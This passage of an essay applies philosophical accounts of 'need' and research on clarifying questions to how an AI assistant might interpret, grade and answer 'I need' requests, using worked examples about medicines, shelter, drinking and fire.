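If "need" always applied to a whole state of affairs, as "must" seems to, both sentences in a pair would be about the same state of affairs in the same context, so they should be true or false together. Shaw's explanation is that some sentences ascribe a need to their grammatical subject and others don't.

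"Seem" and "want" differ in a similar way. "Tom wants to sleep" ascribes a want to Tom, but "Tom seems to be sleeping" only means "It seems that Tom is sleeping". Shaw uses several tests to show that "need" can behave like either verb. It behaves like "seem" in "The cake needs to be eaten by Tom", since a cake can seem to be eaten by Tom but can't want him to eat it. It behaves like "want" in "Tom needs Lucy to sleep", which clearly ascribes a need to Tom. Someone can also be called a "needer", though the word is ugly, while nobody is a "seemer", but Shaw warns against relying much on that test. "Tom needs to sleep" can therefore be read either way, while "Tom has a need to sleep" always ascribes the need to Tom.

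Shaw combines this with Kratzer's semantics by adding that when a sentence ascribes a need to someone, the standard has to come from that person. The king's decree doesn't come from Tom, so it can't make it true that Tom has a need to be executed. Tom's craving as an addict does come from him, so it can make it true that he has a need to shoot up, even though the doctor's medical standard counts against doing so. A noise has no needs, because nothing is better or worse for it.

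Maayan Abenina-Adar and Nikos Angelopoulos had suggested that the standard in such sentences comes from the subject's desires. Shaw rejects this because plants have a need for water and sunlight, but no desires. Wanting something isn't always enough. If Tom dislikes his nose and is considering a risky operation, "Tom has a need for plastic surgery" still sounds wrong. Shaw infers that the subject's welfare takes priority, but only by default. If Tom has been obsessed with his nose for years, the same sentence begins to sound better.

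This partly supports Wiggins's view. One reading of "Tom needs to sleep" is about what Tom requires to avoid harm, and Shaw thinks claims with "need" tend to carry this sort of moral significance, unlike claims with "must". But the reading may come from grammar and context rather than a second meaning of the word. Getting from a need to a moral reason also takes a further premise, since a house plant needs water but you don't wrong it by forgetting to water it.

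The theory relies on judgements about a few sentences, and not everyone will share those judgements. Many people would sincerely say that a man in severe withdrawal needs to shoot up. Even if Shaw's judgements are right, "has a need" doesn't single out categorical needs, because it fits an addict's craving for a drug that harms him as well as a plant's requirement for water.

Adding the word "basic" may not settle the matter either. *Broad, subjective, relative* found that ordinary people were divided about whether basic needs have to do with avoiding harm, and gave more support to the idea that people need what they require to flourish. They also denied that basic needs have to be universal, though the paper suggests that some were thinking of satisfiers, such as sushi, rather than needs, such as food. A person who calls something a basic need may therefore mean much more by it than Wiggins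 or Thomson would.

### What the wording of a request can show

On all four theories, a hearer can't tell the kind of need from "I need X" alone. If the sentence is an abbreviation, the hearer has to find the missing purpose. Wiggins thought the absolute sense carries its purpose with it, but allowed that context may help determine which sense the speaker intends. For Fletcher, the context supplies the standard. Shaw's theory gives some reason to think first of the speaker's welfare, but a strong desire can take the place of welfare. On that theory, when a dependent drinker says "I need a drink", the standard could be his craving or his health.

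Other words in the request can help, such as a clause with "to" or "in order to", which often gives the purpose. But "I need £40 to get my nails done" and "I need £40 to get my prescription" have the same grammar, and a hearer has to know something about nails and prescriptions to see that only going without the prescription is likely to cause serious harm. The clause may also give only the immediate purpose. "I need a charger to make a call" could come from someone who wants to chat or from someone who has chest pains and a dead phone. And as McLeod's point about survival shows, a purpose clause doesn't prove that the need depends on a goal the speaker could give up.

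A missing purpose clause is even weaker evidence of which kind of need is meant. According to Brandon, hearers who can't guess a purpose assume that it is survival or avoiding harm. That may explain how they understand the sentence, but the assumption can still be wrong. Someone who types only "I need two hundred dollars" may be about to lose her home, or may want a coat and prefer not to say so.

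Colton points out that people who are "in need of" a thing lack it, which the verb "need" doesn't imply. "I'm in need of a bed tonight" therefore implies that the speaker has no bed yet. The phrase doesn't show that the need is serious, since a man can be in need of a haircut. "In need" with nothing after it, as in "families in need", usually does suggest hardship, but people seldom describe themselves that way when they ask for something.

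When a request concerns a third person, the grammatical subject may not be the one with the need. Colton observes that an employee who "needs firing" doesn't need it himself, since firing him serves somebody else's interests. "My father needs to go into a care home" is harder to interpret. It could mean that he will come to harm if he stays where he is, or that his family can't go on looking after him. Both may be true, but they call for different kinds of help.

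A stated consequence is usually the most useful cue. Dennis Stampe, whom Shaw quotes, suggested that to need a thing is for it to be necessary that one have it "or else" something bad will follow. Many speakers say what that something is:

- "I need the letter by five or I'll miss the deadline."
- "I need insulin tonight or I'll end up in hospital."

These consequences help a hearer judge how grave the need is, and the times show how urgent it is. They give little indication of whether a substitute would do. For example, the first speaker might manage with an old letter. The person who would suffer may not be the speaker. A father who says "I need to be home by six or the children will be on their own" may have only an instrumental need to get there, but the children's need for an adult could be grave.

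Speakers can also exaggerate or be mistaken. Someone who says "I need a coffee or I'll die" is almost never in danger of dying. Understating a need is more dangerous, because people can't mention a consequence they don't know about. The woman on a blood thinner who asks only how many ibuprofen tablets to take may not know about the risk of bleeding.

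## How an assistant can find out what a request is for

The wording of a request seldom shows what kind of need is behind it, so hearers also have to consider what the speaker is probably trying to do. In the 1970s, psychologists and computer scientists were already studying how people work this out.

### Merchants on the telephone

In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (1979) reported five experiments on when people answer a question literally, when they respond to the request behind it, and when they do both. A young woman telephoned 950 merchants in and around San Francisco, asked each one a single question and wrote down the reply.

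In the first experiment, she wanted to know when shops closed. When she asked "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", nearly all the merchants simply gave the time, and nobody began with "yes". When she asked 30 merchants "Do you close before seven tonight?", 25 told her the closing time, although a yes or no would have been a complete answer.

Replies also depended on why she seemed to be asking. In the fourth experiment, she asked 100 liquor merchants whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5. About half answered yes or no, with or without giving the price, when she first said that she wanted to buy some bourbon, and about two thirds did when she first said that she had $5 to spend. This modest difference makes sense, because someone with only $5 mainly wants to know whether she can afford the bottle.

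In the last experiment, the caller gave no reason for her question, so the 200 restaurant owners had to work one out. She asked some of them "Do you accept Master Charge cards?" or the same question about American Express. Of the 52 who took the card she named, only two also listed the others they took. When she asked about "credit cards", a little over half of the owners who took any gave a list, and when she asked about "any kinds of credit cards", about nine in ten did. Clark explains this by the plan that each question suggests. A caller with one card would name it, and she needs only a "yes". A caller who asks about "any kinds" probably has several cards but not all of them, so she needs the list.

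Some owners gave information she hadn't asked for. Among the owners who took no cards and had heard one of the two general questions, 38% mentioned that they took personal checks. Several other owners told her they were closed that night. These replies make sense only if the owners assumed she wanted to eat at the restaurant and pay without cash.

Most people who ask a restaurant about credit cards want the same thing, which gave the merchants an advantage that many assistants lack. Clark makes a similar point about taxis. A passenger need only say "Grand Central Station" to the driver, but she would need a full sentence to make a stranger in the street understand that she wanted him to take her there. An assistant on a pharmacy's website is in something like the taxi driver's position, while a general-purpose assistant at the start of a conversation is closer to the stranger's.

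### The station clerk

At about the same time, a group of computer scientists were trying to program this kind of reasoning. In 1978, Perrault, Allen and Cohen argued in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* that helpful hearers look for obstacles in the plans they think other people have. If a driver asks where the nearest service station is and that station is closed, a helpful answer is "It's closed". Answering "Two blocks east" would be true but misleading.

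Many of their examples take place at a railway station. A passenger asks the information clerk, "When does the next train to Montreal leave?", and the clerk answers, "At 6:15 at Gate 7". The passenger didn't ask about the gate. The clerk's reasoning might go like this:

1. The passenger has asked me to tell him the departure time.
2. People who ask for something to happen usually want its effects, so he wants to know the departure time.
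3. People at this window want either to board a train or to meet one. This train is leaving, so he probably wants to board it.
4. To board it, he has to be at the right gate at the right time.
5. He has asked about the time but may not know the gate, which could make him miss the train.
6. I should tell him both.

*A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) gives rules for such inferences. Step 2 applies the rule that someone who wants to do something plausibly wants its effects. The rules can lead to false conclusions, and several may apply at once, so the hearer also needs ways to choose between them. One way is to favour conclusions that fit a goal the hearer already expects, which lets the clerk understand even a fragment like "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" Another is to be suspicious of any conclusion that the speaker wants something that is already true.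 That rules out a literal reading of "Can you pass the salt?" when the answer is obvious.

Allen wrote a program that used these rules to play the clerk. It worked on simple English sentences, and its passengers had only a few possible goals. People who type "I need" to an assistant could have almost any goal, so nobody could list them all in advance. A language model doesn't need a list, because its training has given it a good idea of what people usually want when they say particular things. But it still has to infer what someone is trying to do from what they asked for, and this can go wrong in ways that the clerk's case illustrates.

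### Asking about the attempted solution

Suppose a passenger asks when the Montreal train leaves because he wants to go to Windsor and wrongly believes the train stops there. The clerk infers that he wants to go to Montreal and, trying to help, tells him the time, so he takes the wrong train. The clerk's reasoning works only if the passenger is right about how to get what he wants.

Help desk staff often deal with this kind of mistake. Someone has a problem, thinks of a solution, gets stuck on it and then asks only about the solution. Programmers call this the "XY problem", where X is the original problem and Y is the attempted solution. In a well-known example, a user asks how to get the last three characters of a file name. She wants to know the file's type, and her method works for "report.pdf", but for "photo.jpeg" it gives her "peg". If a helper answers only her question, her program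 will fail later.

The same thing happens with needs. Brandon said he needed a new bulb holder when he really needed a working lamp. Someone with a headache who asks how many ibuprofen tablets to take has already chosen the remedy. If she is on a blood thinner, another painkiller may be safer. The mistake could be more dangerous for a man who quit drinking yesterday after years of heavy use and says he needs something to steady his hands before a meeting. He thinks his problem is how he will look to his colleagues, but he may be in withdrawal.

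One sign of a mistake like this is a request that seems odd for any purpose the hearer can think of. Few people have a use for the last three characters of a file name as such. But a helper who suspects mistakes too readily is tiresome, especially to experts with good reasons for unusual requests. It is often best to answer the question and mention the alternative. The assistant can give the programmer her three characters, add a line about how to find the file's type, and let her ignore whichever she doesn't need.

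This works when the helper can guess the original problem. If several guesses are plausible and call for different answers, the helper may have to ask.

### How often present assistants ask

Language models often recognise that a question is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer it directly when simply given the question. Su and Cardie (2026) found this in *Knowing but Not Showing*, which tested models on ambiguous questions, clear ones and clarified versions of the ambiguous ones. Models that also received retrieved text were even less likely to ask what the user meant, perhaps because a passage containing a plausible answer makes the question seem settled.

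In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), researchers removed details from complete requests to make them vague, and two reviewers looked at 100 of the results. Both thought a helper should ask a question first for at least 96% of the requests in one group and for all of those in a second, vaguer group. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B model asked about 2% of the time without instructions to do so. The reviewers' figures were probably higher because they could see the complete requests, so they knew exactly what was missing, and because they didn't have to consider whether a question would annoy the user. These two factors are unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

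Guessing what a request means can lead to wrong answers. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) takes its title from a question in a widely used test set. The question doesn't specify the championship, the date or what counts as rich. The researchers used a language model to find questions like this and fill in the missing details, while keeping the expected answers the same. Models then did consistently better, so some of their earlier errors came from unclear questions rather than a lack of knowledge.

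Assistants that carry out long tasks can also ask badly. *LHAW* (2026) tested such assistants on instructions that left things out. The assistants could question a simulated user, and another model judged their questions. In trials where the assistant asked anything, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to 38% of the time, while Google's Gemini models asked too little 31% of the time. Across all models, the rate of asking too little was 26% overall and 48% in failed tasks. The most common fault was combining several questions into one. OpenAI and Google have both since released newer models, which may behave differently.

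These faults matter for how researchers measure the benefits of asking. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts any outward request for missing information as a clarification, even if nobody answers it. It then estimates how the task would have gone by averaging the results of three runs in which the same model had full instructions. This reasonably estimates what a good question could achieve, but a question that wouldn't have brought out the missing detail gets the same credit as one that would.

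Training can make models ask more often and more usefully. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a test called AskBench, in which a language model plays the user and reveals only what the tested model explicitly asks for, so a question like "Can you tell me more?" would achieve little. The paper also reports that training models with rubrics of what a good exchange should cover improved both their questions and their final answers.

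A good test needs both vague and clear requests, because a model that always asks would score perfectly on the vague ones but annoy users whose requests were clear. *CLEAT* (2026) reports results for a model trained to judge when a question is worth asking. The model asked a question in response to 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test set called IN3, and it was right about whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. The difference from Qwen's 2% doesn't measure the effect of training, because the two studies used different requests, but it does suggest that a language model's reluctance to ask can be changed.

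### When a question is worth asking

These tests mostly treat a request as either needing a question or not. Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how much is at stake. An assistant should ask if

chance that the reply changes the response × loss avoided if it does > cost of asking

A clarifying question takes the user's time, and may annoy or embarrass them or make them give up and leave. When the subject is serious, it is easy to overlook whether the answer would change the assistant's help. If someone has nowhere to sleep tonight, the assistant needs to know which city they are in to find a hostel with a free bed, but not how they lost their home.

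To compare a better word with a lower risk of bleeding, we need a common unit, and minutes of ordinary life will do. In the earlier example, a warning was worth 2.4 points to a woman who would otherwise take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, and an ordinary month was worth 70. On that scale, the warning is worth about 25 hours. The other numbers in the table are also invented:

| Request | Possible question | Chance the reply changes the response | Loss avoided if it does | Expected gain | Cost of asking |
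|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I need a synonym for 'important'" | "What's the sentence?" | 40% | 20 seconds | 8 seconds | 30 seconds |
| "How many ibuprofen can I take for a headache?" | "Do you take a blood thinner?" | 2% | 25 hours | 30 minutes | 30 seconds |
| "I need to know if I can take ibuprofen with my blood thinner" | "Have you taken any already?" | 10% | 10 hours | 1 hour | 30 seconds |

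Knowing the writer's sentence would quite often change which word is best, but the assistant can offer six words and let her choose, so she loses only the time it takes to read the ones that don't fit. The reply about blood thinners would hardly ever change anything, but the question would be worth asking even if only one person in 3,000 took them. The assistant therefore doesn't need an accurate estimate of the chance, and the message gives it no basis for one.

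The loss in the formula must be measured against the best answer the assistant could give without asking. It could give the usual ibuprofen dose and add that people on blood thinners shouldn't take it without medical advice. If nine in ten people at risk noticed and followed the warning, asking would gain only 3 minutes on average. That is still more than the time it takes to ask, but for a less serious danger the warning alone might be enough.

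The rule can also justify too many questions if the assistant applies it to each one separately. Ibuprofen can be risky for people with stomach ulcers or kidney disease, in later pregnancy and in several other situations. A question about any one of these might be worth 30 seconds, but someone with a headache who has to answer ten in a row may close the window and take the tablets anyway. The assistant would do better to ask one question that covers them all, such as whether the user has any medical conditions, takes other medicines or could be pregnant. *LHAW*'s judge might have marked this down for combining several questions, but a user can answer it with one "no".

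### Answering and asking at once

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) describes three ways research assistants respond to unclear requests: asking a question, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of having noticed the problem. An assistant can also combine the first two by answering on a stated assumption and asking whether it is right, so it doesn't have to wait for a reply before helping. The restaurant owners did something similar when they said yes and then listed the cards they accepted in case the caller wanted to know.

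Answering on a stated assumption suits urgent requests because the user gets help without having to reply first. If the job applicant asks at ten to five for a letter due at five, she has no time to discuss its tone. The assistant can write a formal letter, say that it has assumed she wants one, and ask whether she would prefer something warmer. If she doesn't reply, she still has a letter to send.

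The case for answering first is stronger when the need is also grave. If the assistant asks the man with shaking hands how much he used to drink before telling him anything, he may go into his meeting or become too ill to type. It would be better to first tell him that if he was drinking heavily every day, shaking can be a sign of dangerous withdrawal and he should get medical help now. The assistant can then ask how much he was drinking and whether he has other symptoms.

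For the letter, the assistant should assume whatever is most likely, because a mistake would do the applicant little harm. For the shaking hands, it should allow for the most dangerous explanation, even if another is more likely. If only one in five people who sent this message were in withdrawal, the other four would lose a minute and perhaps have an unnecessary fright, while the fifth might avoid a seizure.

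Stating an assumption protects a user much less when the assistant also acts for her. If it wrongly assumes she is travelling alone and books a non-refundable room, she may find out only after she has paid. It should ask before it books, but it can search for rooms while it waits for her answer.

### Whether it is rude to ask

Antony Flew thought it was never inept to ask "What for?" about a need, but many people would disagree if they got that reply to a request. The question can suggest that the request is foolish, or that they have to justify it before getting help. Someone who asks for money for food, or for the address of a clinic, may already have had to explain themselves to several officials. They may also have left out the purpose because it is private.

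Clark's account of conversation helps explain why asking "What for?" can offend. He thinks a cooperative reply has to assure the speaker straight away that the request was legitimate, and not "intrusive, stupid, or otherwise inappropriate". Usually the answer itself does this. If the answer will be delayed, a few words such as "Sure, just a moment" can give the assurance, as some of the liquor merchants did when they went to check a price. A bare "What for?" delays the answer without giving that assurance.

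Clark and Schunk (1980), in *Polite responses to polite requests*, found that people judged a response more polite when it attended to everything the speaker meant. They studied answers to requests, not questions about them, but the finding suggests that a helper will cause less offence by asking for more information if they address the request first. This is another reason to answer and ask in the same reply when possible.

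An assistant can usually ask about the particular fact that would change its answer instead of asking what the request is for. "Do you have somewhere safe to stay until then?" is more useful than "Why do you need a room?", and it doesn't sound like a demand for a reason. It also helps to explain why the question matters, for instance by saying that ibuprofen is risky with some medicines. If the assistant lists the risky conditions and asks whether any of them applies, the user can say yes without saying which.

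Some questions will be unwelcome however the assistant phrases them, and it should weigh that discomfort when deciding whether to ask. If a question about the user's health caused as much discomfort as losing ten minutes, it would still be worth asking when the expected gain was equivalent to half an hour. The same discomfort would be reason enough not to ask why someone wants a synonym, or why they want a clinic's address if their answer wouldn't change it.

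## A procedure for sorting "I need" requests

Once an assistant has worked out what a request is for, it still has to decide how to respond. The procedure below is new and untested, though most of its ideas come from Wiggins, Colton, Thomson and Frankfurt.

1. Identify the likely end. If several are plausible, keep each of them in mind.
2. Compare what would happen to the person with the thing and without it.
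3. If the person would come to harm without it, grade the need by its gravity, urgency, entrenchment and substitutability.
4. Check whether the thing the person asked for would meet the need.
5. Check whether providing it would harm anyone else.
6. Choose the response.

Most requests require very little of this procedure. If a writer asks for a synonym and doesn't get one, the worst result is a slightly duller sentence, so the assistant has no harm to grade and can answer at once.

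### Working through the steps

The second step uses Colton's comparison of two futures instead of Wiggins's definition, because people usually ask for one particular way of meeting a need. If the woman with nowhere to sleep asks for the phone number of one hostel, the assistant has to know what will happen if she can't reach that hostel.

The assistant can also compare what would happen with and without its own help. The woman may be in danger without a bed, but she might find one without the assistant, by phoning her sister or asking at a police station. Comparing what happens with and without the bed shows how serious her need is, while comparing what happens with and without the assistant's help shows how much good a reply could do. An assistant that considered only the effect of its help might treat her need as slight because she would probably manage. It might also send a long, anxious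 message to a man who needs insulin and is already at the pharmacy counter, if it considered only how serious his need was.

The assistant should keep the four grades separate instead of combining them into one score, because each affects a different part of the response. Gravity affects how careful the assistant should be about getting things right. Urgency affects what it should say first. If the need is substitutable, the assistant can offer alternatives. If it isn't entrenched, the assistant may be able to help remove the need. For example, someone who needs a lift to a job interview may no longer need one if the employer agrees to a video call. With a combined score, a grave but distant need and a trivial but urgent one might be rated the same, although they call for very different replies.

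People can be wrong about whether what they ask for would meet their need, as the woman who wants ibuprofen for her headache may be. They may also need to do something rather than have something. Fardell (2020) points out in *Conceptualising Capabilities and Dimensions of Advantage as Needs* that people need to do many things that nobody else can do for them. A man who says he needs a speech for his daughter's wedding may just want something to read out, or writing it himself may matter to him. The assistant can allow for both by drafting a speech with gaps for his own memories of her.

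### The six requests

The table applies the procedure to the six requests, on the assumption that the assistant knows who is speaking.

| Request | Likely end | Without the thing | Grade | Would the thing meet the need? | Harm to others | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I need a synonym for 'important'" | A better sentence | A slightly duller sentence | Nothing to grade | Yes, and several words would do | None | Give a few words |
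| "I need a cover letter by five o'clock" | An interview | A lower chance of an interview | Urgent but seldom grave; an old letter may do | Yes, if it is honest and on time | None, if it is honest | Write it at once and state any assumptions |
| "I need to know if I can take ibuprofen with my blood thinner" | Safe pain relief | She may take it and bleed | Grave; urgent if she has taken some; a pharmacist could also answer | A correct answer would; ibuprofen might not | None | Warn her, ask whether she has taken any, and suggest a pharmacist or doctor |
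| "I need somewhere to sleep tonight" | Shelter | A night outside | Grave, urgent and entrenched; any safe bed would do | Yes | None | Explain how to find a bed tonight and ask where she is |
| "I need a drink" (dependent drinker) | Relief from a craving or from withdrawal | Anything from a bad evening to a seizure | Unclear until the assistant knows his symptoms | Only for tonight, or until he gets treatment | Possible, if he drives | Describe the danger signs, say when to get medical help, and ask about symptoms |
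| "I need a match" (arsonist) | Burning something down | No harm to him | Nothing to grade | Yes | Serious | Refuse to help with the fire |

The last two requests are the hardest, because an assistant often won't know who is speaking.

### The drink

An assistant can't provide a drink, but it can suggest a bar, find an open shop or give advice about drinking. If it knows nothing about the speaker, "I need a drink" probably comes from someone at the end of a long day, and a reply that began by warning about withdrawal seizures would be absurd. A light question such as "Rough day?" suits that person and also gives a dependent drinker an opening to say more.

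Suppose the speaker has already said that he usually drinks heavily every day and hasn't had a drink since yesterday. He may have a craving, or he may be going into withdrawal, and the two call for opposite advice about any alcohol in the house.

Until the assistant knows more, it should stick to advice that is safe in both cases. It can tell him about the danger signs and ask how he feels, but it shouldn't encourage him to drink or to pour his alcohol away.

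Suppose instead that he has no symptoms, doesn't want to stop drinking, and only wants to know which shop is still open. The drink would do him some harm, but the choice is his, and he could find the opening hours on the shop's website. An assistant could reasonably tell him, and mention once that he can get help with his drinking if he ever wants it.

If he had asked the assistant last week to help him stay sober, he would have given it a reason to hold back himself. Even then, it isn't obvious that last week's request should always take priority. People change their minds, and the assistant may be unable to tell a change of mind from a craving.

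### The match

An arsonist and a camper stranded on a freezing night can both write "I need a match." The camper may need a fire to survive, so the message could reflect one of the gravest needs in the table or no need at all. The rest of the procedure depends on knowing the person's end, which an arsonist has good reason to hide.

Suppose the message is "I need to get damp wood burning". With invented numbers, and minutes of ordinary life as the unit, say that:

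- a good answer saves an honest user 10 minutes;
- one sender in 100,000 is an arsonist;
- the answer raises an arsonist's chance of success by only one percentage point, because he could easily learn the same thing elsewhere;
- a serious fire does as much harm as the loss of 50 years of ordinary life, or about 26 million minutes.

The expected harm of answering is then 1/100,000 × 0.01 × 26,000,000 = 2.6 minutes, which is less than the 10 minutes it saves. But suppose the user has also complained bitterly about his neighbour and asked when the street is usually empty. If this raises the chance that he is an arsonist to one in ten, the expected harm is 26,000 minutes, or about 18 days, and the assistant should refuse.

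No assistant could know these figures, but they suggest that it should look for evidence of a harmful purpose in the conversation, since being able to imagine one is a poor reason to refuse. Almost any fact about fire could help an arsonist, but refusing to discuss fire would also deny help to many campers.

The calculation is less relevant when someone says he is going to burn down a house. Most people would think it wrong to help him even if he already had matches and the help made no difference. He may also be in serious trouble, so the assistant can refuse to help with the fire and still ask what has happened.

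### What sorting changes

Sorting can change the order of a reply. Suppose the job applicant asks for her cover letter and adds at the end, "Also, is ibuprofen OK with my blood thinner?" The warning about ibuprofen should come first, even though the letter is her main request and has a deadline. The warning takes only a sentence, and she might take the ibuprofen while she reads the letter.

It can also change how far the assistant goes beyond what the user asked. A few synonyms are a complete answer, but a list of hostels may not be, because the woman who needs a bed might have no money or might arrive after the doors close. The assistant should mention costs and closing times even if she doesn't ask, and suggest somewhere to try if every hostel is full.

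The assistant should check an answer more carefully when an error would do more harm. If it sends someone to a hostel that closed last year, she may walk for an hour on a freezing night and lose the last bed somewhere else. The assistant should check the hostel's details if it can search the web, and suggest that she phone before she sets out. A synonym doesn't need such thorough checks, because a poor one wastes only a few seconds and checking would keep the writer waiting.

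The harm a refusal does varies in the same way. An assistant that won't discuss medicines hasn't made the woman with the headache any safer, because she still has the pain and the packet of tablets, and she may guess at the answer. The consequences of refusing her are mild at noon if there is a pharmacist across the road, but could be severe at three in the morning. An applicant whose assistant won't write a cover letter loses perhaps half an hour.

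Some needs require another person's help, since an assistant can't examine a patient or unlock a door. Referring someone to human help is useful if that help can reach them in time and do what the assistant can't. A referral is more useful when it includes whom to contact and what to tell them, but it is a poor substitute for information the assistant already has. If it is Saturday night and the assistant only tells the woman with the headache to ask her doctor, it has barely helped her.

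None of these changes gives one user priority over another. A hospital with a single organ to transplant has to choose between patients, but an assistant can usually answer thousands of people at once, so taking more care with one person's request for a hostel doesn't delay another person's request for a synonym. The exception is an assistant that passes requests on to a limited number of people, such as the two volunteers on a charity's night shift.

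The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a way to divide scarce things that measures each person's claim by the gap between what she has and what she needs. A woman who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day and gets 1,500 has a claim to 500 more. This works less well for beds. Two callers may each be short of one bed, but the one who has only a doorway to sleep in has a more serious need than the one who has a car. The charity should decide in advance how to rank such calls, since it is responsible for the beds and can be held accountable for the decision.

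### What sorting should leave alone

Users shouldn't have to justify an ordinary instrumental request to get a good answer. A writer who needs a synonym for her essay shouldn't have to explain what the essay is for, or get a careless list because a bad one would harm nobody. Taking extra care over grave needs doesn't justify taking less care over other requests. An assistant that saved its best work for people in trouble would also give everyone else a reason to exaggerate their needs.

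A grave need doesn't justify harming other people either. Suppose a man says he needs £40 for his prescription, and asks for an email that will convince an elderly neighbour he is collecting for charity. His need for the medicine may be vital, but he has no right to defraud her. Wiggins's definition excludes morally unacceptable futures, so by that definition the man needs the medicine but not the email.

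This case also shows why the procedure has the assistant grade the need before checking for harm to others. If it checked for harm first, it might refuse to write the email and stop there. If it has already noticed that he can't afford his medicine, it can refuse and then help him find an honest way to get the medicine, perhaps by asking the pharmacist what help is available.

A need can, however, justify placing a small burden on someone else. A woman who needs shelter may ring a hostel's night bell even though it will wake the warden, and an assistant can suggest that she do so.

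### "Needs-aware" AI

Ryan Watkins and Soheil Human begin *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2022) with how the word "need" rules out alternatives. Someone who says "I need coffee" implies that coffee is necessary and that tea won't do. Politicians and advertisers use the same effect to keep people from considering other options. For instance, "Cryptocurrency companies need national regulations" leaves no room for international rules or self-regulation. This is a good reason for an assistant to check for itself whether a substitute would work, instead of relying on the user's wording.

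Watkins and Human also think that whoever defines needs has power over the people who have them. An AI system that could determine and rank a patient's needs would have much more power than one that only offered treatment options. The procedure gives an assistant a little of this power whenever it grades a need, even if the user makes the final choice.

Human and Watkins (2022), in *Needs and artificial intelligence*, describe a continuum of systems from "needs-blind" ones, whose designers disregard needs, to "needs-based" ones, whose designers treat needs as central. They call every system except the needs-blind ones "needs-aware". They complain that research on conversational AI often assumes people can easily tell their needs from their wants and put them into words, and that it neglects how a system should treat a perceived need differently from other requests. They leave that question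 open, and the procedure above is one possible answer.

They also suggest that developers could use formulas proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the probability that one thing is necessary for another. Applied to shelter, Pearl's measure would estimate what proportion of the people who found a bed and got through the night unharmed would have come to harm without the bed. This resembles the comparison at the second step of the procedure, but it applies to cases that have already turned out well, while an assistant has to judge a case whose outcome is not yet known.

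Watkins and Human hope that AI development will move "from chasing wants, to serving needs". The contrast is useful to a company deciding what to build, since a product can be very popular and do its users little good. It is less useful for answering requests, because much of what people ask assistants for is like the applicant's cover letter, which is neither a passing want nor something she must have to avoid serious harm. An assistant that followed the procedure would be needs-aware on the continuum but far from needs-based, because it would answer most requests without grading anything.

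According to Human and Watkins, none of the ethical frameworks for AI under debate in 2022 made needs part of their design. Developers now publish guidance that refers to users' needs and goals. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to find the response that correctly weighs and addresses the needs of the people they are helping. It lists five things to consider: what people are asking for, the goal behind it, standards they haven't stated, their right to decide about their own lives, and their long-term wellbeing. The list doesn't grade needs by seriousness, but Anthropic also says that when there is a risk to human life, Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. It also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. OpenAI's *Model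 Spec* (2025) treats misunderstanding a task as a risk, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, says that models should work to understand users' goals without steering users towards an agenda. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* explains a later change, under which assistants urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the changes of August 2026 include clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, which could help with users who ask for the wrong remedy.

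### Serving requests as people make them

A rival view is that an assistant should fulfill requests as people make them, refuse only those that would harm others, and not rank the rest. Users generally know far more about their own lives than an assistant can infer from a few lines of text. They also can't plan around a tool that might decide they need something other than what they asked for. Sorting mistakes may also affect some users more than others. An assistant might miss the needs of blunt speakers, such as the farmworkers Weigel and Weigel studied, and show users who write more dramatically concern they didn't ask for.

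Another argument concerns who should decide what matters. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* considers training models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, but objects that this would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company whose assistant ranked needs for millions of people would be making similar judgements about their private lives.

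These are good reasons for restraint, but nobody can serve a request "as made" without some idea of its purpose. The assistant that deleted every file on the desktop arguably did what its user's words allowed. People who hold the rival view therefore have to accept the first step of the procedure. Their view already includes the check for harm to others, so they can reject only the grading.

This makes hardly any difference for the synonym and the cover letter. It matters most when a user doesn't know about a danger. If a woman who has mentioned her blood thinner asks how many ibuprofen tablets to take, an assistant that strictly followed the rival view would tell her only the usual dose. Few people would accept that from a pharmacist. A more moderate version, which lets the assistant mention whatever the user would want to know, still requires it to grade needs. Most medicines have dozens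 of possible side effects, and to choose which to mention, the assistant has to judge how serious and how likely each one is.

### Griffin's scholars and the charge of paternalism

James Griffin's example of scholars who would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment illustrates the risk of letting someone else rank a person's needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics of distribution according to need think it invites paternalism, because some outside agency has to decide what each person needs. Griffin thinks the scholars themselves should judge how much their health matters compared with the other things they care about.

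Suppose they ask an assistant to help them apply for money to build the extension. An assistant that ranked health above scholarship might suggest a gym instead, or add a paragraph on the dangers of sitting all day. Either response would be irritating and slightly insulting.

Defenders of sorting can reply that it doesn't have to overrule anyone. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about public policy, where the people whose needs are at issue can help decide what those needs are. David Braybrooke, Len Doyal and Ian Gough all give them a part in the process. Taking part should be easier in a conversation than in a government programme, since a user can correct an assistant in one line.

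The reply is convincing if the assistant tells people only what they may not know. Griffin describes the scholars' preference as an *informed* desire. The scholars already know that exercise is good for them, so reminding them adds nothing. The woman with the headache may not know that ibuprofen is dangerous with her other medicine. Telling her doesn't replace her judgement with the assistant's, because she can't weigh a risk she doesn't know about.

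The assistant should also be ready to find that its grading was wrong. Braybrooke distinguishes "course-of-life" needs, which nearly everyone in a society has, from "adventitious" needs, which come from particular projects. The library would count as adventitious, but such needs may not always matter less. Fardell argues that if a pursuit is a necessary part of a good life for a particular person, she needs it, even if most people could live well without it. For some of the scholars, the library might be such a need, and at least as serious as their need for exercise equipment.

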